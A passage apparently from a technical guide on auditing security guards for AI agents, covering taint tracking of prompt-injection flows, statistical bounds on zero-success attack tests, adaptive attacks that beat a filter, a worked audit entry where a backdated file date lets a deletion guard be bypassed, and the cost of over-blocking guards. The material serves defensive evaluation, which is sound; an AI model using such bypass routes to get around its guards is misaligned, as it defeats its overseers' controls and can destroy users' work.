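Taint tracking can help find any writers missing from the list. It marks data that an attacker could have written, passes the mark to everything derived from that data, and reports when marked data reaches a sensitive operation. The tracker can follow values as an ordinary program copies them, but in an agent, a language model may reword the data, or the data may influence the model's choices. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that unsafe behavior can come from the influence of data as well as its content.

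Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a tracker called NeuroTaint that looks for three kinds of flow. Attacker-written content may reappear in a tool call, possibly reworded. It may change which tool the agent calls without leaving any words behind. Or the agent may save it in memory and use it days later. NeuroTaint works from the log of a finished run:

1. It builds a graph of what the agent read, saved and retrieved, with a label for each untrusted source.
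2. At each sensitive call, it compares the arguments with those sources, first by wording and then by meaning.
3. If nothing matches, it replaces the untrusted text with something neutral and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call. If not, it reports that the text influenced the decision.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier system, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, largely because it treats any path from a source to a sensitive call as strong evidence of a flow. The researchers built these scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint targets, which probably favors it. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the two systems performed almost equally well.

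Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that had become hard to recognize after being reworded repeatedly or held in memory for a time. In the other three, the content had only influenced a choice. Most false alarms came from outputs on the same topic as the untrusted text, or from facts the model could already have known.

The false alarm rate was 16 in 200, or 8%, which could be a burden in daily use. If an attacker influenced one sensitive call in a hundred and the rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in ten would be correct. The actual share of correct alarms might be higher, since some of the harmless scenarios were deliberately difficult. A stronger model can also review the alarms. In the researchers' test, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed all 203 alarms and rejected every false one, but also 8 real ones.

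In an audit of trusted inputs, the end points are the guard's context values as well as the tool calls. NeuroTaint lets users define their own sources and end points, though Cai and colleagues tested it on tool calls. An auditor could label Alice's incoming mail as a source and the extracted recipient as an end point, run a week of ordinary tasks, and check whether a stranger's text ever reached the recipient value. A clean result would cover only the flows in the log. If a file arrives through a synchronization program that the log doesn't record, the graph has no source to trace it to. The audit takes about a quarter of a second per run, but it runs after the agent has acted, so it can't stop the action.

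### What a result of zero means

Suppose a test makes 40 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

Fei and colleagues' 40 episodes without a successful attack are therefore compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound, 7.5%. A tester needs 299 attempts without a success to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

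Attempts are often not fully independent, so they can provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 40 attempts combine 10 user requests with 4 attacks each, and the outcome depends mainly on the request, they may provide little more information than 10 independent attempts, for which the bound is 26%. Similarly, zero successes in 629 independent AgentDojo tests would give a bound of about 0.5%, but the tests reuse 97 requests, and 97 independent tests would give 3%. Repeating an identical test on a deterministic guard adds no information because the result can't change.

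A larger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, while attackers look for ones that work. In Ma and colleagues' test, PIGuard blocked every fixed injection, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. If a hundred independent attempts with the fixed injections had all been blocked, the upper bound would have been 3%. That bound would have been correct for the fixed wording but would not have predicted the adaptive attack's success rate.

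A report should state how many attempts were made, how many separate requests and attacks they came from, who chose the attacks, and how often the same attacks succeeded without the guard.

### The audit report

The report breaks the claim "the guard is secure," which is too broad to test, into narrower claims and records each in its own entry. An entry lists the claim, the assumption it depends on, the people or programs that could break that assumption, the test, the result, the remaining risk, and the risk's owner. The owner is a person with the authority to fix the problem or accept it.

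The following completed entry for the temporary-file guard assumes an installation that has a 30-day age limit and calculates a file's age from its modification time. The result comes from applying Gong and colleagues' published rules by hand, not from running CSAgent.

| Part of the entry | Temporary-file guard |
|---|---|
| Claim | During a cleanup, the guard permits the deletion of a file only if it is in a designated temporary folder and has not changed for 30 days. |
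| Assumption | The modification time shows when the file's contents last changed. |
| Who could break it | The file's owner; any program running under the owner's account, including archive and backup tools; the agent, if it can run commands. |
| Test | A disposable file, created today in a temporary folder, carries a date of 40 days ago. A scripted agent proposes to delete it after a cleanup request. |
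| Result | Failed. Both rules pass, and the guard permits the deletion. With the true date, the age rule blocks it. |
| Remaining risk | Alice can lose recent work stored in a temporary folder. Her other folders stay protected if the location is correct. Calculating age from the change time would block this deletion, but would still rely on the system clock. |
| Owner | The developer who maintains the deletion policy, who must change the rule or accept the risk by an agreed date. |

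The entry records what failed separately from what still holds. The location rule worked, and the guard's code had no bug. If the developer switches to the change time, the auditor should repeat the test and open a new entry for the clock, because the claim then depends on a different assumption.

The report also needs entries for tests that passed. The result "blocked in 20 of 20 single tests" is useful to a later auditor only if the entry lists the corruptions, the policy version and the test files. A change to any of these, or a new tool that can write to one of the inputs, is a reason to rerun the tests.

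### Choosing a response to a failed input

After finding an input that can be false, missing or of unknown origin, the designer has to decide how the guard should handle it. The five usual responses have different drawbacks.

| Response | Cost in completed tasks | Cost in user attention | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the value | Low if its source can sign it | None | The real source supplies a false value |
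| Drop the value | Tasks that need it may fail | None | A rule loses the restriction that the value provided |
| Ask the user | Low if the user answers promptly | High | The user approves without reading |
| Fail closed | High if the value often fails its check | Low, until the user has to finish the work | Blocking does harm, as with a fall alert |
| Reduce the agent's permissions | Moderate, since some work can continue | Low | The remaining permissions are enough to do harm |

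Authentication is the best response to doubt about who wrote a value, but it would not have helped in the entry above, because the false date really came from the operating system.

Dropping the value can make matters worse, even though it seems cautious. When Fei and colleagues used a prompt to keep identifiers out of summaries, the resulting policies still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking episodes. A missing value should make its rule fail instead of removing the rule. Filters that delete suspicious text also make agents less useful. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half when there was no attack.

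Strict blocking similarly reduced task completion with some guards. DRIFT lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 70.2% to 45.6%, whereas Progent lowered the rate by at most 7 percentage points on any model. CSAgent also completed fewer tasks before its developers refined its policies.

Asking the user recovers some of these tasks. Gong and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause fatigue, and people then approve actions without considering them. CSAgent also logs the answers, which developers can use to improve the policies. If tired users approve everything, the rules will look too strict in the logs, and developers may loosen a rule that was right.

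Reducing permissions often means letting the agent read and draft but not send, pay or delete. This keeps much of the agent's usefulness. But most violations in DeputyBench were reads, so a "read-only" setting isn't safe for an agent with access to confidential records.

A guard can also recover tasks by telling the agent what was missing. Zhao and Lin gave four models a checklist of conditions to confirm, without revealing whether those conditions held. On 12 tasks with protected records, the models handled between 30.6% and 86.1% of pairs correctly without the checklist and at least 97.2% with it. The checklist works only if the agent follows it, so the guard must still enforce the rule.

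A guard can respond differently to problems with different inputs. If the temporary-file guard can't read its policy, it should fail closed, since every decision depends on the policy. If one file has no date, the guard can skip it, continue the cleanup, and list all the skipped files at the end so that Alice can review them together. If Alice's intent is unclear, asking her once before the cleanup starts takes less of her time than asking about each file.
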